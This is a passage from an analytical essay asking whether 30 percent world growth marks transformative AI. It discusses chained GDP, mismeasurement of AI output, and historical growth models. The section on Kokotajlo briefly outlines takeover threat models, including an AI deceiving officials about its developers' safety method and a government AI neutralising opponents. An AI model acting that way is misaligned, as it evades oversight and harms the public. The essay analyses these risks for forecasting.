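| 3 | 10% | 11.8% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 7% | 8.9% | 66.0% |
| 5 | 5% | 6.9% | 79.1% |

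After five years, the economy is about 1.8 times its original size on the chained measure and 7.3 times at original prices, although the factories' output is the same in both cases. A forecaster using original prices would call growth explosive in the second year, while one using chained prices never would.

The weighted average is only a rough guide when a sector's output doubles within a year, because it uses only the shares at the start. Fisher's formula, the official method, also uses prices at the end, when the product is cheaper. It gives total growth of about 17 percent instead of 21.6 if the sector keeps a 20 percent share of spending throughout the year, and just under 6 percent instead of 6.9 if it keeps a 5 percent share. Under the official method, a sector therefore needs a somewhat larger share to bring total growth to 30 percent than the weighted average suggests. Even by the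 weighted average, a sector that doubles its output every year in an otherwise ordinary economy has to hold about 29 percent of all spending. For it to keep that share, customers would have to find new uses for the product about as fast as its price fell.

### Wentworth on smooth growth curves

American real GDP has grown roughly sixfold since 1960. Wentworth (2021), in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds this suspiciously low, since a laptop and a smartphone with an internet connection would have cost far more than a lifetime's income in 1960, if anyone could have made them at all. Wentworth explains the low figure with an imaginary economy that produces only apples and brass. People first buy three units of each at a dollar a unit. Then a new technique cuts the price of brass to ten cents, and they buy fifteen units of brass and still three of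 apples. Growth is 200 percent at the old prices and 36 percent at the new ones.

Wentworth concludes that real GDP mostly tracks the goods that technology has changed least, because everything else becomes cheap and so counts for little in the total. He applies this to the common argument that growth has been smooth through every earlier technology and should therefore stay smooth with AI. He says the GDP curve would look smooth even after a huge leap in AI, because statisticians would calculate it at prices from after the leap, when some things, such as paintings by the old masters, would still be expensive.

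This holds for GDP at the prices of a single recent year, but the American series Wentworth starts from is chained, as he acknowledges in a disclaimer. Fisher's formula applied to his numbers gives growth of about 102 percent in the year of the new technique, which is not smooth. Later prices don't enter that link of the chain, so the jump would stay in the record however cheap brass became. Wentworth thinks the lesson is similar under chaining over long periods, but he grants that rapid growth in one sector can lift chained GDP for a few years, until that sector's prices have fallen far enough.

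The jump in his example is easy to see because brass made up half of all spending when the technique arrived. If brass had made up 1 percent, the same breakthrough would have added only about 2 percent to GDP. Whether a leap in AI would show up in chained GDP therefore depends on the share of spending that went, just beforehand, to the things AI made cheaper. A leap that lowered the prices of most things people buy would show up clearly.

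Commenters also disputed whether giving cheap goods a low weight is a flaw. One commenter on Wentworth's post pointed out that wine made in 2058 can't be bought at any price today but will be quite affordable then. Its price will have fallen from infinity, but nobody will be infinitely richer. Prices reflect how much people value a little more of something, so a low weight is correct for a good they already have plenty of. If people always divided their spending among goods in the same proportions, chained GDP would track their welfare perfectly, no matter which prices collapsed. Wentworth replied that he was asking what a forecaster can learn from GDP about the course of AI, not how well it measures consumer welfare. I think both are right about their own question, but the low weight that is correct for welfare also makes GDP a poor measure of technical change.

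How quickly a new product becomes cheap also affects GDP. Another commenter, maximkazhenkov, imagined a pill that gives everyone thirty more years of health. If the pill starts out very expensive and gets cheaper gradually, GDP rises a great deal, because each increase in sales counts at a high price. If it costs almost nothing from the start, it adds little to GDP and puts much of the healthcare industry out of business, so the statistics might even show a recession.

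### Trammell on new goods

Philip Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, has a more fundamental objection, which better price data wouldn't answer. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell (2026) argues that full automation could enormously increase what people can produce while measured growth rose, stayed the same or fell, depending on the new goods that automation brings.

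Chained growth measures prosperity well if everyone has the same tastes and people who become richer buy more of everything in the same proportions, which economists call homothetic preferences. With such preferences, more real consumption always makes people better off, and the order in which technologies arrive doesn't matter. Real preferences aren't homothetic, because the share of spending that goes to food falls as people get richer, from nearly all for someone close to starvation to almost none for a billionaire.

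In one of Trammell's examples, food is the only good, and its output grows by 5 percent a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the supply of performances grows by 1 percent a year. People can enjoy only so much food, so as it becomes abundant they shift their spending to music, and measured growth falls from 5 percent towards 1. They still eat as much as they would have without music, and they can go to concerts as well. If the quartets later disappeared, GDP would fall, leaving people with the same food as in a world that had never known music but a lower recorded GDP. Real GDP therefore depends on an economy's history as well as on what it now produces.

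The same arithmetic applies to automation. Suppose robots double the output of every existing good each year, but people spend 98 percent of their money on goods the robots invented, whose output grows by 1 percent. Measured growth is 0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × 1, or about 3 percent, which is today's rate. In the Baumol effect, slow sectors also hold down growth, but people usually apply it to work machines can't do, whereas in Trammell's argument machines can do everything.

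New goods would slow measured growth only if spending moved to them and their output grew more slowly than average. The output of many new goods has instead grown faster. Semiconductor output, for example, has grown much faster than the output of musical performances. Trammell gives two reasons why greater variety might still slow measured growth. Research effort has to cover more products, so each improves more slowly, and producers of a new good often have to learn by making it, which limits how fast they can expand at first. The first reason is strongest when the number of researchers is fixed. If robots also do the research, their numbers can multiply, and progress on each product would slow only if variety expanded faster than research effort.

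Trammell presents the slowdown as a possibility, and his central guess for a fully automated world is growth six or seven orders of magnitude above today's. He bases this on how quickly machines might copy themselves, and he takes the octopus, which can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, as a lower bound for what is physically feasible. But he is very unsure what preferences for variety would be like in such a rich world, and he also allows for goods in fixed supply. Although he thinks full automation will probably happen, he gives even odds overall that measured growth peaks at no more than ten times its current rate, which is roughly the 30 percent threshold.

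New goods can also make measured growth look steadier than growth in the goods themselves. *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2024) models an economy that introduces a constant number of new goods in each period. In this model, real GDP as statistical agencies measure it can keep growing at a positive rate even though the quantity, quality and variety of goods don't grow exponentially.

Trammell argues that valuing everything at the prices of some earlier year would not avoid these problems. If the oceans turned into orange juice, output measured at last year's supermarket prices would grow enormously, but the economy would be much as before, except that people near a beach would have free juice.

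### What the statistics miss

Trammell's objection would apply even if statisticians could observe every price and quantity perfectly. They can't, and AI makes measurement harder. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) describes four gaps that matter for any growth threshold.

Free services are the most obvious omission from GDP. In 2025 ChatGPT had an estimated 400 million weekly users and about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service. GDP counts the subscriptions as household spending but leaves out free use. Search engines and social media have caused the same problem for years.

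Quality is harder to track in services than in goods. Statisticians can adjust a car's price for a better engine, but they often measure a hospital's output by its costs or revenue. If AI helps doctors catch more diseases for the same money, recorded output stays the same. The problem is worse in public services, which many countries value at the cost of their inputs. A school or welfare office that gets better results on a smaller budget may then appear to produce less.

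Changes in how firms work leave little direct trace in economic statistics. Coyle and Poquiz compare this with the arrival of steam power, when tables of industrial inputs and outputs would have shown more steam engines and cotton, but not the factory system. A modern example is an airline that burns less fuel because it uses AI to plan its routes. Some changes also reduce recorded output. If a chatbot answers a legal question that someone would have paid a lawyer to answer, a transaction disappears from GDP, although the client is at least as well off. The economists Charles Hulten and Leonard Nakamura call this output-saving technical change.

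Finally, the data centres behind an AI service may be spread over several countries, so it is hard to say which country's investment and capacity produced the service. This distorts national GDP far more than GWP, as did the patents that companies moved to Ireland.

Most of these gaps cause official figures to understate growth, but estimates from 2026 suggest that they are still far too small to hide growth of 30 percent.

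*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) estimates the consumer surplus from AI chatbots in the US, meaning their value to users beyond what they pay. The survey offered each person a single sum, chosen at random between $1 and $500, to give up all such tools for a month. The shares who accepted each offer imply an average value of $98 a month in July 2025 and $124.50 in March 2026. Multiplied by the number of users, that gives $116 billion a year in 2025 and $172 billion in 2026. Consumers worldwide paid only about $14.2 billion for these services in 2025. An update by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *What is generative AI worth?*, puts the surplus at $183 billion in July 2026. Individual valuations had fallen slightly since March, so the increase came from new users.

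These are answers to a hypothetical offer, and they varied widely around the average. Half of the users in March 2026 would have given up AI for a month for about $11, while 12 percent refused even $500. The estimate may also be too low, because it ignores any value above $500. But if it is right, and statisticians had added the whole surplus to GDP, growth would have been about 0.2 percentage points higher, since the surplus rose by $67 billion between July 2025 and July 2026 and the American economy produces about $30 trillion a year.

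A larger correction comes from the falling price of AI. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) treats the AI sector as a separate country trading with the human economy. It estimates that the sector's GDP was about $251 billion in 2025, and that it grew by about 145 percent that year in nominal terms. Other firms use most of this output as an input, so ordinary national accounts include it only in the value of those firms' products. The paper then adjusts for quality using the price of AI output at a fixed level of benchmark performance, which falls by about 94 percent a year even after allowing for longer answers. With this adjustment, the sector's real GDP grew by more than 2,600 percent.

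In 2023 dollars, that makes the AI sector of 2025 worth $31.2 trillion. This figure measures how much AI output has multiplied since 2023, not how much of the economy AI now makes up, so it would be a mistake to compare it with the output of the whole American economy, which is about the same size. Whelan warned in 2000 that chained-dollar amounts for different parts of the economy don't add up to the total, especially when relative prices have changed a lot. His main example was people who subtracted computers from GDP.

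Korinek and McKelvey also calculate that this hidden improvement could have added at most 2 percentage points to American growth in 2024 and 4 in 2025, assuming every gain in quality had passed directly into final goods. They doubt that the true effect was close to this, because better benchmark scores don't translate neatly into economic value, and they don't claim that the headline figures are materially wrong today. Still, 4 extra points would have raised American growth in 2025 to roughly 6 percent. An error of that size could determine whether growth had passed a 5 percent threshold, but it couldn't turn ordinary growth into 30 percent.

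The gap could also close suddenly. So far, improvements in AI have mostly lowered its price, much as better chips lowered the price of computing. Korinek and McKelvey expect this to change if AI becomes a close substitute for human workers, because buyers would then compare its price with wages, and the price might fall more slowly. Growth in AI output would then start to show up in GDP.

### Other yardsticks

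Total factor productivity (TFP) leaves out the boost from building data centres, but it is calculated from real GDP, so any fault in real GDP carries over. For example, if people shift their spending to string quartets, measured TFP growth slows along with output growth. Coyle and Poquiz add that TFP lags behind changes in the economy.

Energy use can be measured without a price index, and Coyle and Poquiz suggest national electricity output as an indicator of AI use. Trammell recommends energy for a different purpose, tracking how fast civilisation is using up its available resources. The weakness of energy use as a measure of output is that the amount produced with each unit of energy can change. By Korinek and McKelvey's estimates, AI's electricity bill in the United States about doubled in 2025, while its physical computing capacity tripled and its quality-adjusted output rose more than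 twentyfold. Better software could transform an economy with only a modest rise in energy use, and an economy could also double its energy use just by expanding its existing activities.

Counting physical output works for one product at a time. Tonnes of steel or numbers of robots are easy to understand, and nobody has to agree on a price. But a count can grow rapidly without much else changing. American computing capacity for AI, for example, grew by more than 200 percent a year in both 2024 and 2025, far above any threshold in the debate. Combining several products into a total again requires choosing weights, and most of what rich countries produce is services, which can't be counted this way.

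Consumer surplus includes the value of free goods and is closer to what people care about, but it is hard to extend from chatbots to the whole economy. If people were asked how much money they would accept to give up water for a month, no sum would be enough. Adding up such answers for every product would give a total with no clear meaning.

Chained real GWP seems the best measure for a 30 percent threshold. It can grow by 30 percent only if output of the things people spend money on grows that fast on average, so a boom in one cheap product or the use of outdated prices can't falsely push it past the threshold. However, it may stay below the threshold during a transformation that comes mainly through free services or slow-growing new goods.

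The forecaster also has to specify how to weight each country's growth. The International Monetary Fund's headline figure for world growth weights countries by their output at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for differences in local prices, while the World Bank's uses market exchange rates. If a country made up 20 percent of world output at purchasing power parity and 15 percent at market exchange rates, 30 percent growth there would add 6 percentage points to the IMF's figure and 4.5 to the World Bank's. The wording proposed earlier should therefore begin "Annually chained real GWP, at market exchange rates", or name purchasing power parity instead, and identify the organisation whose series will settle the question.

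## Checking whether fast growth and transformation coincide

If a forecaster specifies chained GWP, the weights and a three-year run above 130 percent of the earlier peak, anyone can check whether growth has passed the threshold, but passing it may not coincide with transformation. Growth could pass the threshold in a world that most people wouldn't call transformed. The much more serious problem is that AI could transform the world while growth stayed near 3 percent.

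### Fast growth that changes little

GDP includes the machines that firms install as well as the goods that households buy, so output can grow quickly while daily life barely changes. Suppose households buy three quarters of world output and the rest is investment. Household consumption keeps growing by 3 percent a year, while investment in chips, data centres and robots grows fast enough to bring total growth to 30 percent. If relative prices stay the same, investment must more than double in the first year. After three years, output is 2.2 times its starting level and the world has met the definition, but almost two thirds of that output is investment and households consume only 9 percent more than before.

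The owners of those machines could do things that nobody could do three years earlier. Someone who cares about military or political power would count that as a significant change, even if living standards had changed so little that others could say nothing much has happened yet.

Cases of fast growth without transformation become harder to construct the longer the growth lasts. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection*, a debate about explosive growth, one participant calculates that ten years of 20 percent growth in GDP per person would equal about 90 years of growth at the usual 2 percent. Ninety years was once enough to get "from covered wagons to rocket ships". Several years of growth near the threshold would therefore be good evidence of a transformation, though a brief burst might not be.

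### Losing control before growth speeds up

The stronger objection is that growth may speed up too late. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo (2020) argues that people who want to reduce the risks from AI should care most about the "point of no return", when they lose most of their ability to do so. He expects them to lose it gradually. He thinks this point will probably come before world growth becomes noticeably faster, which he takes to mean 9 percent a year or more, but grants that it could come at the same time or years later.

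Both events would be effects of advances in AI. Let *t<sub>G</sub>* be the date when AI becomes capable of speeding up world growth, and *d<sub>G</sub>* the delay before it actually does. Let *t<sub>P</sub>* and *d<sub>P</sub>* be the corresponding date and delay for the point of no return. Growth gives a warning only if

$$t_G + d_G < t_P + d_P.$$

The two sums would be about equal if the same abilities led to both events and the delays were similar. Kokotajlo sees no reason to expect this and puts the burden of proof on anyone who does.

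Several of Kokotajlo's scenarios depend on delays before AI speeds up the world economy. Firms have to design and test products, build factories and compete with established businesses. Seizing power can be quicker, and Kokotajlo points out that Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Regulation could lengthen the economic delay if it kept AI out of most industries until AI was powerful enough to get around the rules.

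High running costs could also allow transformation without fast growth. A system that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but a political faction needs only one very clever adviser. An AI with harmful aims might not need to take power. It might only have to persuade officials that its developers' safety method had worked, at a time when many respected people already believed this.

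In other scenarios, the AI has no aims of its own. A company or government that dismissed the risks could use AI to win the argument about them, or persuasion tools could damage public debate so badly that nobody could agree on safeguards. A catastrophe may also be easier to cause than faster economic growth. Kokotajlo wrote that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, while none could speed up the world economy.

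He also describes a case in which Christiano's doubling criterion gives the wrong answer. A government requisitions the country's main computing centres and builds an AI as capable as a human, at a cost of $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI soon neutralises its opponents, but it is too expensive to change the economy much, so growth rises gradually and GWP doubles in four years before it doubles in one. This counts as a slow takeoff by Christiano's criterion, although the decisive event happened quickly and near the start.

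Kokotajlo would instead judge how slow a takeoff is by the conditions before the point of no return, such as whether smaller accidents gave people a chance to learn, whether many different AI systems and projects existed, and how widely people worried about the risk. The commenter Ofer suggested adding whether influential people anticipated each major capability. These conditions are harder to measure than GWP, but Kokotajlo prefers an imprecise definition that captures the right thing over a precise one that doesn't.

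### Replies to Kokotajlo

Kokotajlo uses European conquest as his historical precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. One reader replied that growth was already unusual before 1700. The population of the United Kingdom grew by about 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 1500, which was fast by earlier standards, and by 0.39 percent a year between 1500 and 1700. The reader suggested that, on a modern timescale, this would be like American output doubling in 15 years and then again in 7, with the upheaval becoming obvious during the second doubling. Kokotajlo conceded that the precedent supported his argument less than he had thought.

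The reply also matters for the choice of threshold. Doubling in 15 years means growth of 4.7 percent a year, and doubling in 7 years means 10.4 percent. If this history repeated, a 5 percent threshold would give some warning, but a 30 percent threshold would give none.

Matthew Barnett strengthened Kokotajlo's case by quoting a textbook by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt. Steam engines, electric dynamos and computers all required costly reorganisation, so a major technology may at first lower output and productivity. Such a drop would lengthen *d<sub>G</sub>*, the delay before growth.

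Kokotajlo reports that Christiano still expects growth to accelerate first, because AI products will take far less time to develop than earlier products did. Firms could then put a system to work and speed up the economy in the months or years before a much better one arrived. The two men therefore disagree partly about how quickly firms can deploy AI compared with how quickly laboratories can improve it.

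On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* gave about an 80 percent chance that language models would *not* push yearly GDP growth above 20 percent within ten years. The reader gave the same probability to risks from AI persuasion materialising in that time, for example by influencing major political outcomes. Another reader pointed out that an AI could carry out a dangerous project without paying anyone, so the project would not be counted in GDP.

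Political obstacles could also keep growth low, even without a loss of control. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”*, a short post, considers a world in which governments keep very capable AI out of housing and medicine. It also gives the example of computers replacing typists, which would have been clear from a count of workers by occupation but hard to find in GDP.

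Kokotajlo shows that growth is an unreliable warning sign, but not how often it would fail. Having many scenarios makes it more likely that at least one will come true, but by less than their number suggests, because several rest on the same assumption that AI gets good at politics before it gets cheap. The argument is also weaker against Cotra's definition, which supposes that AI is used wherever it is profitable, than against one based on actual growth. Her definition would still cover AI that a government hoarded or regulators held back, but not the $10,000-an-hour system, which few employers could use at a profit.

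### What the vagueness costs

In 2021 Karnofsky published a series of posts forecasting when TAI would arrive. He defined it there as AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future" and focused on AI that could automate all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He put the chance of something close enough to qualify at more than 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

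A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that nobody could check such a forecast. The commenter argued that comparing AI's effects with those of the Industrial Revolution didn't help, because computers might already have met that standard. The world economy almost tripled between 1760 and 1840, while between 1940 and 2020 it grew about thirtyfold, on estimates by the economist Brad DeLong, and one superpower fell as another rose. Even at 3 percent a year, the economy would have grown about elevenfold over those later 80 years.

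This comparison uses the total rise in output over 80 years, while Cotra compared growth rates before and after a change. It also counts growth that computers can't have caused. On the same estimates, the economy more than tripled between 1940 and 1965, when very few businesses owned a computer. Still, the commenter is right that "at least as profound an impact" doesn't specify which comparison to make.

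The commenter found Cotra's growth definition more precise but thought it missed what people worry about. If the world economy grew by only 1 percent a year for another 150 years, it would be about 4.5 times its present size. AI could still change the world completely by then and permanently fix one set of values in place.

Karnofsky agreed that the term was vague and unsuitable for professional forecasters. But he thought it described something important, and he hadn't seen a better way to describe it. He liked Cotra's version, and noted that a footnote in her report allows for AI that is transformative without having the stated effect on GDP. The commenter replied that "transformative AI" was hardly clearer than "advanced AI" or "powerful AI", and asked why a concept unsuitable for forecasters was suitable for a forecast of the year such AI would arrive.

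The term "transformative AI" (TAI) has clear cases but no sharp boundary, though forecasts that use it can still be useful. Suppose a forecaster gives a 45 percent chance to a future that everyone would call transformed, 45 percent to one that nobody would, and 10 percent to borderline cases. The chance of TAI is then between 45 and 55 percent. That range is precise enough for a funder deciding whether to take AI seriously, but it wouldn't settle a bet if the world ended up in the borderline 10 percent.

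A dispute is semantic if both sides expect the same events and differ only over what to call them. The dispute over whether computers have already been transformative is mostly semantic, because the two sides can agree on every fact about the past 80 years. One way to test whether a dispute is semantic is to replace the disputed word with a description, such as "GWP grows by 30 percent in a year", and ask each side for a probability. If the probabilities match, the two sides disagree only about the word.

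Karnofsky and the commenter would answer some of these questions differently. Karnofsky believes that enough automation of research would make science advance dramatically faster than ever before. The commenter thinks automation will probably be gradual, with growth rates much like today's, since computers already do much of the work that scientists once did by hand. They would disagree about this whatever terms they used, and Kokotajlo and Christiano would likewise still disagree about whether growth or the point of no return comes first.

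### Crediting growth to AI

Growth is hard to credit to AI partly because evidence is lacking. American productivity growth has risen from 1.5 to 2.2 percent a year, but Syverson (2026) notes that the acceleration began when AI investment was still small compared with the economy. The acceleration also coincided with a rise in new businesses and job changes as the country emerged from the pandemic. AI may be contributing now even if it didn't start the acceleration, and Syverson finds this more plausible the longer the acceleration lasts.

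Better data would help with that question, but the commenter on Karnofsky's series raised a problem that perfect data wouldn't solve. Growth usually has several causes that depend on one another. If growth rose tenfold and couldn't have done so without software, but software's share of the economy stayed the same as today, would software count as transformative?

Suppose growth is 3 percent a year. Either AI or cheap robots alone would raise it to 5 percent, but together they raise it to 30. Without AI, growth would fall from 30 percent to 5, so AI seems responsible for 25 of the 27 extra points. By the same reasoning, robots are also responsible for 25, which makes a total of 50, almost twice the actual increase. Splitting the 27 points evenly gives each 13.5, but then AI's share is well short of the 27 points needed for a tenfold acceleration.

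The definition has to specify which of these methods to use. Under the simplest rule, AI qualifies if growth would have stayed below the threshold had AI not improved after a stated year, such as 2025. In the example, AI qualifies even though robots would pass a similar test. Naming a year also keeps decades of ordinary software from counting. Forecasters would still have to estimate what would have happened otherwise, but they would at least be estimating the same thing.

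### Defining AI by what it can do

Definitions based on capability avoid the problem of deciding whether AI caused the growth, and people can check whether an AI meets them before the economy responds. LessWrong's encyclopedia-style entry *Transformative AI* distinguishes "artificial general intelligence", which refers to abilities, from TAI, which refers to effects on the economy, state power and international security.

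Abilities are hard to specify too. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* observes that people differ enormously in how well they do any kind of mental work, so "human-level" could mean the level of an average person, a professional or the best in the world. Setting a very high percentage can also make the result depend on the least important cases. For example, if the test is whether AI can replace 99 percent of current fully remote jobs, the date it is met may depend on a few jobs that the law reserves for humans.

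The 2024 draft by Brynjolfsson and colleagues lists several other tests. OpenAI's scale has five levels, from conversational AI through reasoners, agents and innovators to systems that can do the work of a whole organisation. Mustafa Suleyman, an AI entrepreneur, proposed testing whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million within a few months. This is easy to check, but a trading program could pass by winning money from other traders without producing anything. Brynjolfsson and colleagues hold that no single indicator has a sharp boundary for TAI, and this applies to these tests as well as to growth.

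Another problem with counting the share of human tasks that AI can do is that the set of tasks keeps changing. Suppose machines take over a tenth of everyone's current tasks each year and people fill the time with new ones. After ten years, machines do 65 percent of the tasks on the original list, yet everyone may still have a full day's work. A count based on the tasks people do at the start of each year would show 10 percent each time.

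One remedy is to keep the list of tasks fixed. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, a guide to choosing which event to forecast, includes the share of 2020's cognitive tasks that AI has automated. This target is stable, but the list goes out of date, much as fixed base-year prices do. By 2040, the tasks of 2020 might be a small part of paid work, and automating them all would be weak evidence about whether anyone still needed human workers.

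### Late 2026 as a test case

By late 2026, AI had proved famous mathematical conjectures and was writing most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, while recorded economic growth remained ordinary. The main definitions give different verdicts on this situation:

| Definition | Met in late 2026? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Growth above 30% (Davidson; Erdil and Besiroglu) | No | World growth is close to its usual rate |
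| TFP growth three to five times normal | No | US productivity growth has risen by only about half |
| Tenfold growth if people used AI wherever profitable (Cotra) | Probably not | Much work is still physical, but the answer depends on an estimate |
| Most of the work in 2016's jobs, at human cost (Karnofsky) | No | Too many of those jobs involve physical work |
| All of scientists' work on a technology as important as industry (Karnofsky) | Too early to tell | People would credit the technology only later |
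| OpenAI's fourth level, innovators | Arguably yes | AI has produced important new mathematics |
| A "qualitatively different future" (Karnofsky) | Disputed | The term has no sharp boundary |
| Point of no return (Kokotajlo) | Unknown | People might recognise it only afterwards |

The verdicts differ partly because the world spends very little on proving theorems, so even a huge increase in the number proved barely affects GDP. Code written inside AI laboratories affects growth mainly through the products that other firms later build or buy.

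The gap between AI's abilities and economic growth supports one part of Kokotajlo's argument. He criticised people who reasoned that TAI must be at least five years away because otherwise AI would already be adding visibly to world growth. Anyone watching only GDP would have missed the arrival of AI that could settle famous conjectures, so the absence of a boom is weak evidence about what AI can do. But the gap doesn't show that the point of no return will come before rapid growth. Christiano's prediction is about which of these comes first, and world growth has not yet accelerated.

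## Judging from history whether 30 percent growth is possible

World output has never grown by 30 percent in a year, but its growth has sped up in the past. Davidson's 2021 report considers how much weight those accelerations deserve. He finds two long trends in the data that lead to incompatible forecasts.

### Two trends that disagree

American output per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870, with the Great Depression as the only large exception. A forecaster who starts in 1870 and extends that trend to 2100 would predict 2 percent growth in the most advanced economies and slightly more for the world.

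Data going back to 10,000 BCE show economic growth accelerating. In Roodman's series, growth in gross world product rose a hundredfold between 5000 BCE and the early 1900s, from 0.03 to 3 percent a year. The world economy took about 3,000 years to double ten thousand years ago, but its most recent doubling took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019. Extending this trend gives 30 percent growth within a few decades.

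Part of the conflict comes from comparing output per person in rich countries with total world output. But the conflict remains when one looks only at rich countries. Davidson finds that growth in the United States, England and France speeds up in data that begin in 1700 but looks steady in data that begin around 1900.

### Roodman's power law

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) explains how he built the GWP series and fitted a curve to it. The first value, for 10,000 BCE, is $1.6 billion in 1990 prices. That is an estimated 4 million people multiplied by $400 a year, the economist Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. Most people lived barely above subsistence until 1800, so the early part of the series is mainly an estimate of population. By 2019 output had reached $73.6 trillion.

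Exponential growth, in which the percentage rate stays constant, fits this series badly. A power law, in which the rate rises with the size of the economy, fits it much better. Without its random shocks and one very small term, Roodman's model is

$$\frac{\dot Y}{Y} = sY^{B},$$

where *Y* is GWP, *Ẏ* is its yearly increase, and *s* and *B* are constants. If *B* is zero, growth is exponential. If *B* is above zero, a bigger economy grows faster. Roodman estimates *B* at about 0.55, so each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>0.55</sup>, or 1.46.

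This sends output to infinity by a definite date, because each doubling takes only 68 percent as long as the one before. If one doubling takes 20 years, the next takes about 14 and the one after that about 9, so infinitely many doublings take a total of 63 years. The time left before output becomes infinite is 1/(*Bg*), where *g* is the current growth rate. The fitted model's growth rate for 2020 is about 7 percent, which gives 26 years and a date close to Roodman's median of 2047. At the actual rate of about 3 percent, the formula gives 61 years.

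Roodman added random shocks to his model because events such as the fall of Rome and the Black Death pushed output off any smooth curve. He hoped the shocks would make infinite output possible but not inevitable, but they made almost no difference. When the model starts from 2019, its 95 percent range for the date when output becomes infinite is 16 years either side of 2047, and the chance that this never happens is 1 in 10<sup>69</sup>. Its median date for the first year of 30 percent growth is 2043.

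Nobody in this debate expects output to become infinite. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and predicted, apparently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The population growth rate instead peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since halved.

Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that the world economy is unstable in the long run. In the technical version, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020), he notes that output stays finite if the model includes the economy's effect on natural resources, and that an explosion can then turn into a collapse. In a 2026 version of the paper, he uses the historical model to challenge a more conventional forecast that growth will settle at 2.5 percent a year or less, though he considers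 that forecast reasonable.

Davidson treats the model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that the model stops applying at some point, much as Newton's mechanics works well at lower speeds but fails near the speed of light. He argues that physical limits will eventually end any acceleration in growth, but that this is only weak evidence that they already have. He also notes that in some other models growth keeps accelerating without output ever becoming infinite.

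This is a fair answer to the objection, but the trend would have to continue for a long time for growth to reach 30 percent. With *B* at 0.55, growth rises from 3 to 30 percent only after output has grown 66-fold. If the acceleration stopped when the world economy was 20 times its present size, growth would peak at about 16 percent.

The curve's errors are also systematic. For each date, Roodman fitted the model to the earlier data and compared its prediction with actual output. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predictions, while output at the four dates since 1990 was between the 20th and 30th. He concludes that 19th-century growth broke with the past, and that recent growth has been slower than earlier history would suggest.

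Growth has stalled before and then recovered. Output grew only 1.7-fold between 200 BCE and 1000 CE, and not at all between 1200 and 1400. During the much shorter slowdown since 1970, output has grown 5.4-fold. In Roodman's model, that increase should have made growth about two and a half times faster, so this slowdown is harder to dismiss as a random pause than the earlier ones.

To correct for this, Davidson built a variant that starts from today's actual growth rate. It divides history into periods in which output grew 1.6-fold and measures how much growth changed from one period to the next. It then projects future growth by drawing from those changes at random, giving more weight to recent ones. This moves the median date for 30 percent growth from 2043 to 2093. The variant gives a 10 percent chance that such growth comes by 2036 and about a 15 percent chance that it never comes.

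### How much depends on ancient data

Nobody measured world output in 5000 BCE, so Roodman's model relies on estimates for ancient times. To test the effect of errors, he moved every estimate to the top or bottom of its uncertainty range, and the median date for explosive growth changed by less than five years. Ancient growth was very slow under all plausible estimates, which is enough for the model to show acceleration.

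Leaving out the early data altogether matters much more. Davidson refitted both models to shorter series and recorded the median year in which growth first passes 30 percent:

| Data begin in | Roodman's model | Davidson's variant |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 2043 | 2093 |
| 2000 BCE | 2046 | 2090 |
| 1 CE | 2051 | 2092 |
| 1000 | 2091 | 2082 |
| 1300 | 2098 | 2089 |
| 1600 | 2171 | 2117 |
| 1800 | 2213 | 2302 |

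Roodman's model fits poorly when the data series begins in 1300 or later, so the dates it predicts from those series are rough. Still, a forecast of explosive growth this century clearly depends on data from before 1600.

Those early data leave the rate of acceleration uncertain. When Davidson used only the data up to 1600, he got a *B* of 0.18, which implies explosive growth in 2951. Dropping the data point for 10,000 BCE raised *B* to 0.50, almost as high as in the full series. The data since 1800 gave a *B* of 0.03, which implies nearly exponential growth.

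The evidence that growth accelerated at all is better. Benjamin Jones, in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, a review of Davidson's report, cites an argument by the economist Lant Pritchett that doesn't rely on ancient statistics. Americans now earn about 100 times what a person needs to avoid starvation. At 2 percent a year, income grows 100-fold in about 230 years. If growth had always been that fast, Americans in the 1790s would have been on the edge of starvation and their ancestors could not have survived, so growth must have been far slower for most of history.

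Pritchett's argument doesn't show whether growth rose gradually or all at once. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) challenges smooth acceleration and favours a single slow rise in growth between about 1500 and 1900. Roodman replied in the comments that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether *B* equals 1, although any value above zero is enough for growth to keep accelerating. Karnofsky's best guess, in *A note on historical economic growth* on Cold Takes, is that the data fit gradual acceleration reasonably well but ambiguously.

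This dispute affects the date of explosive growth more than its possibility. If growth rose in a single step, there is no trend to extend, but another step could still follow. The economist Robin Hanson, who divides history into such steps, tentatively predicted in 2000 that the next would come by 2100 and leave the world economy doubling every two weeks or faster. Davidson doubts that anyone can time the next step from so few examples. But he thinks someone who rules it out needs to explain why growth has stepped up before but won't again.

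### Ideas, people and the break around 1880

A fitted curve doesn't explain why growth accelerated or why it later stopped accelerating. Davidson's preferred explanation is a feedback loop between ideas and people. Suppose that every 100 new ideas, such as better farming methods, allow the population to double. A small population might need 3,000 years to have 100 ideas. A larger population has ideas faster, so the next 100 might take 1,000 years and the 100 after that only 300.

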